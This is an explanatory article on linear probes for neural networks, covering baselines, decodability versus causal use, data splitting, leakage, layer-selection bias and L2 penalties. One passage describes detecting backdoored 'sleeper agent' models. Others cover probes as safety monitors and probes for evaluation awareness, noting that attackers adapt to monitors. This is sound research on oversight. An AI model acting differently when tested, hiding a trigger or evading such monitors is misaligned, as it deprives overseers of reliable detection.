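# Linear probes: held-out testing, L2 regularisation, capacity, and whether a readable property is a used one

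## What a linear probe is and what its score might show

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activity to predict some property of the network's input. The property might be the part of speech of a word, the emotion in a voice recording, or whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. Researchers first used probes to study what information a network carries at each stage of its processing, and developers now also use them as monitors that take little compute to run on deployed language models. Probes are easy to train, but it is harder to decide what their accuracy means, and much of the research on probing addresses that question.

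### From a network to a score

A neural network computes its output in a series of steps called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, or vector, into another. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer then computes one vector for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a text of ten tokens produces 320 activations.

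The word "run" is a verb in "they run every day" and a noun in "a long run". Its activations differ between the two, because the layers add information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. To test whether the activations at layer 10 separate the two uses, a researcher collects a few thousand sentences containing words that can be either, labels each such word as noun or verb, runs the network on the sentences and saves the layer-10 activation of every labelled word. The network is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while the probe is trained.

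The usual probe is logistic regression. It has one weight for each number in the activation, collected in a vector w, and one extra number b. For an activation h it computes a weighted sum and squeezes the result into a probability with the sigmoid function σ:

p(noun | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For example, if an activation were h = (0.5, −1, 2), with w = (1, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.6, the sum would be 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. The probe would then give "noun" a probability of σ(1.0), or about 73 per cent.

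Training consists of finding the w and b that make the correct labels probable. The standard measure of failure is the cross-entropy, the average over all N examples of the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

If the word in the example was a noun, it adds −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, to the sum; if it was a verb, the probe assigned the correct label a probability of only 0.27, and the example adds about 1.31. Confident mistakes add much more to the sum than hesitant ones. The loss is convex in w and b, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

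With more than two classes, each class k gets its own weight vector aₖ and number bₖ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(k | h) = exp(aₖ·h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ·h + bⱼ)

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a probe of this form on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word of English newspaper text. The probe tagged 97.2 per cent of the words correctly.

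That percentage is the accuracy, which is the share of examples outside the training set for which the probe's most probable class is correct. An accuracy means little on its own. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. At a minimum, the score should be compared with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always choosing the most common class. If 85 per cent of the marked words are nouns, a probe that scores 87.8 beats that baseline by only 2.8 points.

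Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, shows how much the baseline can matter. Liu trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations after wrong answers to medical exam questions, to pick out "overthinking", cases where the model answers a question correctly in most attempts but fails in a long chain of reasoning. The probe reached 71.6 per cent accuracy, while always answering "not overthinking" gives 66.7. It recognised 90 per cent of the other failures but only 34 per cent of the overthinking ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average over the two classes, was therefore 62.3 per cent, a statistically reliable but small signal. The paper's abstract calls the 71.6 figure balanced, which contradicts its own results section.

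### Thermometers and diagnostic classifiers

Belinkov traces the idea to 2015 work by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied it to image recognition and used the name "probe". They fitted softmax classifiers to the activations of successive layers and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points. Training the probes never altered the network. In one demonstration, they built a needlessly deep network of 128 layers with a shortcut around its first half. The network trained successfully, but probes in the bypassed half detected no useful signal, which the network's overall loss would not have revealed.

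A group in Amsterdam developed much the same tool and called it a "diagnostic classifier". In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, which extended a paper of the previous year, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained a small recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, to solve bracketed sums, and then tested which method it had learned. After reading the 3 in 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), a solver that works bracket by bracket should hold −1, the value of the innermost bracket, while one that keeps a running total should hold 6. Linear classifiers trained to predict each sequence of intermediate values recovered the running total far better, with a correlation of 0.95 against 0.52.

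Hupkes and her co-authors concluded that the network roughly follows the running-total strategy. They compared two rival hypotheses, which provides better evidence than a single score would. But they also gave a general rule that high accuracy indicates that the network computes the hypothesised information. A probe's accuracy alone doesn't justify that rule, because it only shows that a classifier can predict the information from the activations.

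### Decodable, easy to extract, used

Early papers took a good score to mean many things. Belinkov lists terms such as the "quality" of a representation and the "readability" and "extractability" of its information, and notes that papers often use them without defining them. Most of these terms express one of three claims.

A property is decodable if a stated kind of probe can predict it from the activations better than a stated baseline. It is easy to extract if a simple predictor can do this with a modest amount of training data. The network uses the property if changing only that property in the activations changes the network's output.

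Even the claim that a property is decodable needs care, because the probe itself learns. Hewitt and Liang ask whether a high score shows that the activations encode parts of speech or only that the probe has learned to tag. A later section covers their test, which trains the same probe on random labels.

A property can be decodable without being easy to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw hexadecimal code. The code contains the same information as the picture, but a person could not quickly find the lion in it. They also trained linear probes on a handwritten-digit network with random, untrained weights, and the probes' error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent as the image passed through the layers. The layers could not have added information about the digit, because each layer's output depends on the digit only through that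 layer's input. A theorem called the data processing inequality guarantees that such an output carries no more information about the digit than the input does. The information that the later probes used was therefore already in the image, in a form that a linear probe could not fully exploit.

The same paper has a more dramatic result for ResNet-50, a trained image classifier with 1,000 classes, where the probe's error is 0.99 at the input and 0.31 after the last block of layers. This result is harder to interpret, because Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by averaging each channel over the whole image. If they also did this at the input, the first probe received only three numbers, the average red, green and blue, while the last received 2,048. Some of the gap in error would then reflect information lost in the averaging.

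A probe can also find a property that the network's answers do not depend on. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny two-layer transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on strings of nested brackets. The correct closing bracket depends on which opening bracket it has to match. Probes predicted the nesting depth from the activations, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but removing the directions the probes relied on did not reduce the model's accuracy. The researchers then blocked a single link in the model's attention, the operation that lets one token draw on another. This link connected a closing bracket to its opening partner. Accuracy on long-distance pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link.

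This is good evidence that the final answer does not depend on the depth information where the probe found it. It is weaker evidence that the network never uses depth, because further interventions by Sharma and her colleagues suggest that the attention step uses the depth and distance directions to compute where to attend. The models are also far smaller than any in practical use. Belinkov describes a case that avoids the first problem, from his work with Ravichander and Hovy. They trained models on data in which the property had the same value in every example, so information about it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

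*Beyond Decodability* (2026) reconstructs activations from properties, the reverse of what a probe does, and measures how much each property contributes. In a speech model tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still read speech sounds from the top layers with non-trivial accuracy, although those sounds accounted for a negligible part of the variation in the activations. A probe can therefore get a respectable score on a property that explains very little of that variation, though the network could still rely on such a faint signal.

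### Which purpose needs which claim

A probe can work as a monitor whether or not the network uses the property it detects. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agent" models, which researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid's team built a detector from pairs of generic exchanges, such as one in which the model answers yes and one in which it answers no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The detector separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, although its training data contained no examples of the trigger. Barez and colleagues accept this as a proper use of a probe, but their list of improper uses includes claiming that a model uses a property.

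A monitor does need the property to stay readable on new data, so a high score on data resembling the training set is not enough. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes at Google DeepMind that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, trained with the sigmoid and cross-entropy described above. Running a probe takes far less computation than having a second language model read every prompt, because the activations already exist. But existing designs trained on short prompts failed on long ones. New designs, some of them nonlinear, handled prompt length, but broader generalisation also required more varied training data. Users who adapt their attacks to the monitor remain a largely unsolved problem.

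A property can explain a model's behaviour only if the model uses it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls variables "epiphenomenal" if they are readable in the activations but have no causal connection to the output. An explanation based on such a variable would be wrong, however accurate the probe. A tempting shortcut for testing use is to look for cases where the probe is right and the model is wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer picked the correct answer out of about fifty candidates in 73.9 per cent of the trials that the model had got wrong. The paper takes this as evidence that the answer was "present but not used".

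*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample to this kind of reasoning. A language model turns its last activation into a score for each candidate and, in the simplest case, outputs the candidate with the highest score. Suppose a model always gives class zero the highest score, but its score for another class varies in a way that reveals the correct answer exactly. Whenever the model is wrong, a probe on the activation is still right, and so is a decoder that sees only the scores. The information reached the scores intact, and the error arose in picking the highest one. Showing that information was lost between the activation and the scores would require comparing a decoder of each on the same trials. Even a clear gap between the two decoders would not show that the missing information caused the wrong answers.

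Editing requires a direction in the activations that changes the output when the activations are shifted along it, and the probe's weights may not provide one. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), on how language models represent true and false statements, compares logistic regression with a simpler probe whose direction runs from the average activation of the false statements to the average of the true ones. The two are about equally accurate, but the difference of averages has more causal influence on the model's output. Logistic regression is fitted to separate the labels as well as possible, so its weights will tilt away from the truth direction if that cancels interference from another feature.

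The layer where a property is easiest to read may also be the wrong one to edit. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) added a "joy" direction to the activations of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that handles text, audio and images, and measured how much more joyful its text became. At the layer where probes transferred best from audio and images to text, the effect was +0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for a random direction. Spread over four earlier layers, it was +0.55. The paper reports this as a 26-fold gap, but it compares one layer with four. Adding the direction at layer 18 alone gave +0.15, about seven times the effect at the best layer for probing, and with only 30 prompts the interval around that result just includes zero. The best layer for probing is also the last in the network, so no later layer can act on the change. The general warning seems sound,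 but the factor of 26 is not a fair estimate of the gap.

Liu had even less success. None of the 29 steering configurations reliably corrected the overthinking that the probe could partly detect. A related probe for whether an answer is correct was somewhat useful for deciding when the model should decline to answer. On new questions, it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and about 57 per cent for the best standard uncertainty measure.

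## Splitting the data so that held-out accuracy can be trusted

A probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels if there are few enough examples. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a study with 100 prompts and 8,192 numbers in each activation. A probe would fit its training labels perfectly in that study even if the activations contained no information about them. Researchers therefore score probes on held-out examples, which should play no part in fitting the probe or choosing its settings. But a held-out score can still be far too high if the held-out examples are near-copies of the training examples, or if the researcher used them to pick the best of many probes.

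### Training, validation and test sets

The standard procedure is to divide the labelled examples into three sets. Researchers fit the probe's weights on the training set and use the validation set to choose the layer and the strength of the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. They use the test set once, after making all their choices, to get the final score. If they switch to another layer after seeing the test score and then test again, they are using the test set as a second validation set.

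Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, used this procedure to test whether a language model's activations reveal if a document is relevant to a search query. Their main dataset contains human relevance grades for 11,386 pairs of a query and a document, but only 54 different queries. For each model, they took these steps:

1. Divide the 54 queries into five groups, called folds, of ten or eleven queries each, and set one fold aside for testing.
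2. Divide the remaining queries into a training group and a validation group.
3. For every layer and each of 13 penalty strengths, fit a probe on the training queries and score it on the validation queries.
4. Keep the layer and penalty with the best validation score, and score that probe on the test fold.
5. Repeat with each of the other folds as the test fold, and average the five scores.

For the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, step 3 produces 416 candidate probes per fold, and only one of them contributes to the reported result.

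Many researchers also standardise the activations before fitting the probe, by subtracting the mean of each number in the activation and dividing by its standard deviation. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw a benchmark during training, computes these statistics on the training folds only and then applies them to the test fold. Computing them on all the data would let the test examples influence the probe. The effect of a few shared means is probably small, but the same rule applies to steps that use the labels, such as keeping only the numbers that correlate best with the property, and breaking it there can greatly distort held-out accuracy.

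With few examples, a single test set is too small to be informative. If 20 of 100 examples go into the test set, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Cross-validation, as in the steps above, tests on every example once. Nested cross-validation also replaces the single validation group in step 2 with a second round of cross-validation inside the training data. *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses nested cross-validation to choose the penalty for a probe that predicts one type of response before the model has begun to answer. It then reruns the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels, which shows how high the accuracy can get by chance.

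It is less clear how much nesting matters in practice. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares nested and ordinary cross-validation for probes that detect correct answers, but its ordinary version fixed the number of dimensions at eight and so left out the search for the best number, which is the step that would cause optimistic bias. The paper reports no such bias. It measures AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Qwen2-7B scored 0.905 with nesting and 0.910 without, and GPT-2-Large scored 0.788 with nesting and 0.761 without.

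### Leakage between related examples

Probing datasets often contain several examples that share a question, template or person. A random split of the rows puts some of these related examples in the training set and others in the test set. This overlap, called leakage, can let the probe score well by using features that the related examples share.

Suppose a researcher has 500 pairs of replies and wants to know whether activations reveal which reply in each pair a person preferred. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the other reply's activation from the preferred reply's to get Δ, then adds two rows to the dataset: Δ with the label "first reply preferred", and −Δ with the label "second reply preferred". Suppose also that the preferences were coin tosses, so there is nothing to learn.

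The researcher splits the 1,000 rows at random, 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing, and fits a probe with 2,048 weights and no constant term. With more weights than pairs, the probe can fit every training row. About 80 per cent of the test rows have their mirror image in the training set. If the probe has learned that w·Δ is positive, then w·(−Δ) is automatically negative, so it gets all of these test rows right. It guesses on the others and gets half of them right. Its expected accuracy is

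0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

If both rows of a pair always go to the same side, the expected accuracy is 50 per cent.

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, corrects this mistake in the paper's first version. The original linear probe picked the preferred reply 84.5 per cent of the time. In the corrected version, which splits by pair and also uses more data, the figure is 61.5 per cent. A rule based on the replies' length and the size of their activations reaches only 52.9 per cent, so there is some signal, but it is far weaker than the first version claimed.

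Leakage can also push a score below chance. Another of Kirin's original probes judged each reply separately and was right only 21.75 per cent of the time. For 74 per cent of the test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set. Both replies follow the same conversation, so their activations are similar, but their labels are opposite. The probe therefore tended to give the test reply its partner's label. The first version of the paper treated the low score as a discovery that preference seemed to exist only as a comparison between replies. When both replies in each pair are kept on the same side of the split, the probe labels 54.9 per cent of replies correctly.

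*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a similar case, with pairs of nearly identical prompts that differ in whether the text contradicts what the model has memorised. At layer 8, accuracy was 24.4 per cent with a random split and 56 per cent when pairs were kept together. The best layer reached about 88 per cent, so the leaky scores would have been useless for choosing a layer. On balanced data, a score far below chance is a reason to check the split before interpreting the score.

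The remedy is to put each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Bernardelle and colleagues, for instance, keep all documents for a query together. Tokens from the same text should usually stay together too, because they share a topic and a context. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) groups its examples by word, so that no word appears in both training and test data. A later section covers probes that memorise words.

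A leaky split can reverse the ranking of two methods. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares ways of detecting false answers to questions about scientists, including a small nonlinear probe and a method that measures how the model responds to perturbations. On Mistral, the probe was slightly ahead under a random split, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.846. When all questions about a person stayed on the same side of the split, the probe fell to 0.681 and the perturbation method to 0.824. The probe had apparently learned facts about particular people that did not help with people it hadn't seen.

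Grouping does not always lower the score, but you can only find out by running the grouped test. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses probes to detect corrupted reasoning, and keeping all variants of a problem on the same side of the split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in any of five models.

The right group to split by also depends on the claim. *Beyond Decodability* includes a probe that identifies speakers from their voices. Every speaker has to appear in both the training and test sets, because the probe cannot identify a speaker who was absent from the training set. A good test score then supports a claim about new recordings of known speakers.

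Two habits help keep training and test data separate. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) assigns each group to the training or test set with a hash, a fixed calculation on the group's name. A random shuffle would change the split whenever the dataset grew, and old test examples could end up in the training set. Kirin recommends checking that no group appears in both sets. The code for a companion paper, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), makes this check.

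### How choosing a layer inflates the score

Choosing the best of several probes by their test accuracy inflates the winner's score. Suppose that none of a model's 32 layers contains any information about a property with two equally common values. On 100 test examples, each layer's probe will score 50 per cent on average, with a standard error of 5 points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 60 per cent on average. With 10,000 test examples, it would score about 51. The real inflation is usually smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations and make similar errors, but researchers often choose among more than 32 probes. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, and used a single evaluation set to select the best one for each training dataset,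 so the winners' scores on that set are no longer held-out scores.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the inflation for models trained on recordings of brain activity. If M(s) is a probe's score at layer s, and ŝ is the layer with the best validation score, their selection penalty is

π = maxₛ M_test(s) − M_test(ŝ)

Over 36 combinations of model, dataset and trained or untrained weights, π averaged 0.034, with a maximum of 0.191. In nine of these combinations, an intermediate layer looked better than the output layer when the layer was chosen on test data, but worse when it was chosen on validation data. For the LuMamba model on an Alzheimer's dataset, the intermediate layer's apparent advantage of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. The test set has 159 short recordings from only four people, which may explain why the result changed so much.

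The penalty somewhat overstates the inflation, because only part of it comes from luck in the test scores. Another part arises because a small validation set can pick a layer that really is worse. Bernardelle and colleagues report the same comparison. They call choosing the layer by its test score an "oracle" setting and state that it is not a valid way to select a model. They measure agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across six models and three versions of the task, the oracle's advantage averages about 0.013 and never exceeds 0.037. Using the oracle would not have reversed any of the 18 comparisons between the probe and the model's own stated judgement.

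Other studies also found small effects. *Character Information in Language Models* probed twelve layers per model and found an average inflation of between 0.001 and 0.019 on each task. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) found that scores at each model's three best layers differed by less than 0.015, so the choice among them hardly mattered. The danger is greatest when the test set is small or comes from only a few people, or when the conclusion depends on a small difference between layers.

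Some papers use test data when choosing which layer to report. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, trained probes to distinguish 28 emotion labels in Reddit comments. They reported results at the layer where an automatic clustering of the activations agreed best with the labels. The clustering used all 36,308 comments, including those later used to test the probes, and they acknowledge that their scores are not a fully nested estimate. The bias is probably small, because they chose the layer by cluster agreement and not by the probe's score. The probes' macro F1, which weights every emotion equally, ranged from 0.360 to 0.404 across seven models. Differences that small need more caution, especially since the rarest emotion, grief, has only 39 examples.

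### Intervals over folds, seeds and groups

Researchers often repeat an experiment with several random seeds and report the spread, which is informative only if the seed changes something relevant. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so fitting it to convergence twice on the same data gives the same probe. Jeon and colleagues therefore report a single number for frozen, pretrained models on datasets with a fixed split, where the spread over seeds would be zero. On their other datasets, each seed draws a new split by person, so the spread includes differences between people.

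The spread over folds shows how much the score depends on which groups are in the test set. In the search experiment, the kappa for Qwen2.5-7B on the more lenient definition of relevance was 0.354, with a standard deviation of 0.083 over five folds. Dividing that deviation by √5 does not give a valid standard error, because the folds are not independent. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested its own procedure, with grouped folds and five seeds, on random noise. Cross-validation made the scores vary more than the theoretical formula predicts, so a significance test based on that formula would produce too many false positives.

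An alternative is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the test data, with replacement, and recomputes the score. Each draw should take a whole group. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* resamples questions instead of individual answers, because answers to the same question are not independent. Similarly, the uncertainty in the search experiment depends more on its 54 queries than on its 11,386 pairs.

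### Confounds that survive a random split

A random split gives the training and test sets the same composition. If another feature correlates with the property throughout the dataset, it will do so in both sets, and a probe that relies on that feature will score well on the test set.

In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays, using 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages. All but two of the 806 Italian essays are at the intermediate level B1 or below, while 373 of the 488 essays in one English collection are at the next level, B2, or above. A probe could therefore predict proficiency quite well by recognising the language or the essay topic.

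When the researchers held out a random fifth of the essays, the probes averaged 0.587 on a version of kappa that penalises large errors more heavily. When they held out a whole collection at a time, the average fell to 0.379 according to the paper's text, although the figures in its table average closer to 0.36. A baseline that used only the length of essays, sentences and words scored 0.446 on the random split and 0.336 on new collections, so the probes lost most of their advantage over it when tested on new collections.

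Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned features of the collections and not a general notion of proficiency. The first half is well supported, but the second is harder to establish because the collections also differ in how raters assigned the levels. A probe that measured proficiency perfectly would still score lower if one university's B1 were another's B2. They also mention that Chi and colleagues obtained about 0.67 on essay prompts that were not in the training data, with essays that all came from similar groups of American students.

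Sometimes researchers introduce a confound when they build the dataset. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a probe on captions had an AUROC of 0.996, but the two classes came from different sources, and the score dropped to 0.730 after the researchers gave them the same formatting. The paper treats leakage and confounds as separate problems. For example, balancing the topics in a set of homepages still left related pages on both sides of the split.

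Other confounds are part of language itself. *Beyond Decodability* points out that many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe could predict the category from activations that only encode which word it is. The paper's reconstruction method, called an "encoding probe", can separate the two because it uses several sets of features at once. The contribution of syntax is the increase in reconstruction error when the syntactic features are left out and the word features remain:

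contribution of syntax = E(all features except syntax) − E(all features)

If the activations encoded only the words, this difference would be about zero. It was positive for BERT, a text model from 2018, and for two speech models, although removing the word features increased the error more. The activations therefore contain something beyond word identity, but it may not be grammatical category. The syntactic features also include the word's position and the sentence's length, either of which could explain some of the difference. The method controls only for features that the researchers thought to include.

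### Testing monitors on new data

Such confounds are a practical problem for probes used as monitors, because the data they monitor will differ from their training data. Probes for "evaluation awareness" are meant to detect whether a model's activations distinguish a test from ordinary use. But benchmark questions tend to have a recognisable layout, so a probe that detects the layout would score well on any random held-out split. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote prompts so that benchmark questions and ordinary prompts each appeared in both formats. It concludes that such probes may respond to the format, and that developers who rely on them could overestimate how much a model knows about its situation. The study covers only linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B.

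*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) shows how a random split can give false reassurance. The paper wrapped identical tasks in several phrasings of "this is a test" and "this is real use". Directions computed from separate halves of the tasks agreed well when the phrasing was the same, but much less when it differed. The choice of phrasing also determined whether evaluation awareness appeared to increase or decrease with model size. Averaging over many phrasings could solve this problem, but adding more tasks would not.

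A better test holds out a whole type of data. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* trained its probes on four types of reasoning error, and they also detected a fifth type held out of training. Transfer between datasets is less dependable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained monitoring probes on competition problems from MATH and tested them on school-level word problems from GSM8K. Ordinary probes had an AUROC of only 63.0, where 50 is chance. Describing each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of example activations, called anchors, raised this to 75.3. But anchors did not help when probes were moved between two datasets of harmful content, where the averages were 77.9 with anchors and 78.3 without. Kramár and colleagues found that transfer was a weakness of both their cyberattack probes and language models used as classifiers,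 and their error bars were too large for them to recommend a single probe design.

In a transfer test, as in any other, the test data should play no part in fitting, calibrating or choosing the probe. In the study with anchors, the researchers took all labels for fitting and calibration from the original dataset and used the new dataset's labels only for the final score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose among 32 layers by cross-validation on its training data, keeping related pairs together, and then tested on separate datasets. A developer who picks the probe that transfers best to a new dataset has used that dataset for validation, and needs another to measure how well the probe works on unseen data.

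## What the L2 penalty does to a linear probe

When a probe has more weights than training examples, many different weight vectors usually fit the training labels perfectly. The L2 penalty favours short weight vectors. This can improve held-out accuracy, but it also changes the direction of the weights, which matters to anyone who wants to interpret that direction or edit activations along it.

### How many examples a probe can fit

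In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings a linear classifier can fit. Given N points in d dimensions, there are 2^N ways to assign each point one of two labels. A labelling is linearly separable if a flat boundary can put all the points of one class on one side and all the others on the other side. If the boundary must pass through the origin, the number of separable labellings is

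F(N, d) = 2 Σₖ (N−1 choose k), for k from 0 to d − 1

The probe's constant term b lets the boundary move away from the origin, which has the same effect as adding one dimension. For the four corners of a square, d is therefore 3, and a linear probe can produce F = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. No straight line can produce the other two, which put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class.

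Dividing F by 2^N gives the share of labellings that are separable, which equals the probability of at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If N is no larger than d, there are at most d − 1 tosses, so every labelling is separable. If N is 2d, the share is the probability of fewer heads than tails in an odd number of tosses, which is exactly one half.

In high dimensions, the share of labellings a probe can fit drops sharply around N = 2d. For activations of 2,560 numbers, plus b, d is 2,561, so the share is one half at 5,122 examples. The probe can fit about 96 per cent of all labellings of 5,000 examples, but fewer than 1 per cent of those of 5,300.

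Cover's count assumes that the points have no special alignments, but activations sometimes have them. For example, if two texts start with the same word, a model that processes text from left to right produces identical activations for that word in both, so no probe can give the two copies different labels. The count also covers only training labels. A perfect fit to 1,000 training examples in 2,560 dimensions is no evidence that the activations encode the property, but a perfect fit to 50,000 would be.

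### Why unpenalised weights grow without limit

When the labels are separable, logistic regression without a penalty has no best solution. If the two labels are +1 and −1, the loss on example i depends on its score m:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m = yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b)

A separating probe has a positive m for every training example. Doubling w and b doubles every m, which lowers the loss without changing any predicted label. The loss on an example is 0.31 at m = 1, 0.13 at m = 2 and 0.00005 at m = 10. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the average loss can get as close to zero as you like but never reaches it. An optimiser that keeps running will therefore keep increasing the weights.

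The direction of the weights does settle down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for a probe without a constant term it approaches the maximum-margin direction. This is the unit vector u for which the closest training example is as far as possible from the boundary:

u* = the u of length 1 that maximises minᵢ yᵢ(u·hᵢ)

This happens because an example's pull on the weights shrinks roughly as e^(−m). If two examples have scores of 5 and 6, the first pulls about 2.7 times as hard as the second. After the weights grow fourfold, the scores are 20 and 24, and the first pulls about 55 times as hard. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary affect the direction of the weights.

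*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, describes the weights late in training as still growing in length while their direction slowly rotates. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) shows that the direction converges to its limit at a rate of 1/log(t) after t steps, even with large step sizes. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore only halves the bound on the direction's distance from its limit.

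In practice the optimiser stops long before then, so an "unpenalised" probe depends partly on its stopping rule. The documentation for scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, a widely used implementation, gives a default limit of 100 iterations. It also warns that an unpenalised fit requires linearly independent data columns, which is impossible with fewer examples than dimensions.

Longer training can also make the probe's probabilities worse. A held-out example that the probe gets wrong with m = −1 has a loss of 1.31. If the weights grow tenfold, its loss rises to 10, although the predicted label stays the same. Soudry and colleagues note that further training can be worthwhile even while validation loss is rising, because the direction may still be improving.

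*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points to standard theorems by which classifiers with a large margin generalise well, which is a good reason to prefer the maximum-margin direction to other separating directions. The theorems give reason to expect a probe to generalise only if its margin is large compared with the size of the activations, since any separable labelling has a maximum-margin direction, even if the labels are random.

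### The penalised loss and its conventions

The L2 penalty adds the squared length of the weight vector to the average cross-entropy L:

J(w, b) = L(w, b) + α‖w‖², where ‖w‖² = w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²

The penalty usually excludes the constant term b. Larger weights now increase the penalty, so a single w of finite length minimises J. With all weights and b at zero, the probe gives both classes a probability of one half, and J is ln 2, or about 0.69. The best probe's J is at most this value, so α‖w‖² is at most 0.69 and ‖w‖ is at most √(0.69/α).

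Software often expresses the strength differently. Many probing papers report scikit-learn's C, which multiplies the loss instead of the penalty:

C × (total loss over N examples) + ½‖w‖²

Dividing by CN turns the total loss into the average loss and gives a penalty of ‖w‖²/(2CN). The conversion is therefore

α = 1/(2CN)

A smaller C means a stronger penalty. The default is 1.0, so the function applies a penalty even if the caller doesn't choose one. The conversion also depends on N, the number of training examples. With C = 0.1, α is 0.0104 for 480 examples and 0.000104 for 48,000. It is reasonable for the penalty to matter less with more data, but a paper that reports C should also report N.

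The conventions are changing, which makes mistakes more likely. In version 1.10, scikit-learn deprecates C in favour of a parameter called alpha, equal to 1/C. This is not the α defined above. Its developers had discussed the name in scikit-learn's *RFC New parameters for penalties in LogisticRegression*, where one pointed out that alpha already had different meanings in different models, depending on whether the software scales it by the number of examples. scikit-learn's *Linear Models*, the library's user guide, gives yet another version for generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. These settings all describe the same penalty for 480 examples:

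| Parameter | What the software minimises | Equivalent value |
|---|---|---|
| α as defined above | average loss + α‖w‖² | 0.0104 |
| C in LogisticRegression | C × total loss + ½‖w‖² | 0.1 |
| alpha in LogisticRegression | average loss + (alpha/2N)‖w‖² | 10 |
| alpha in generalised linear models | average loss + (alpha/2)‖w‖² | 0.0208 |

Entering 0.0104 as the new alpha in LogisticRegression would make the penalty 960 times too weak.

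### Why standardise the activations first

The figures in that table come from *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, in which Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to distinguish short-term from long-term answers. For example, one question about what an organisation should focus on has the short-term answer "firefighting and troubleshooting" and the long-term answer "culture-building and capability development". The probes read the activation at the last token of the answer.

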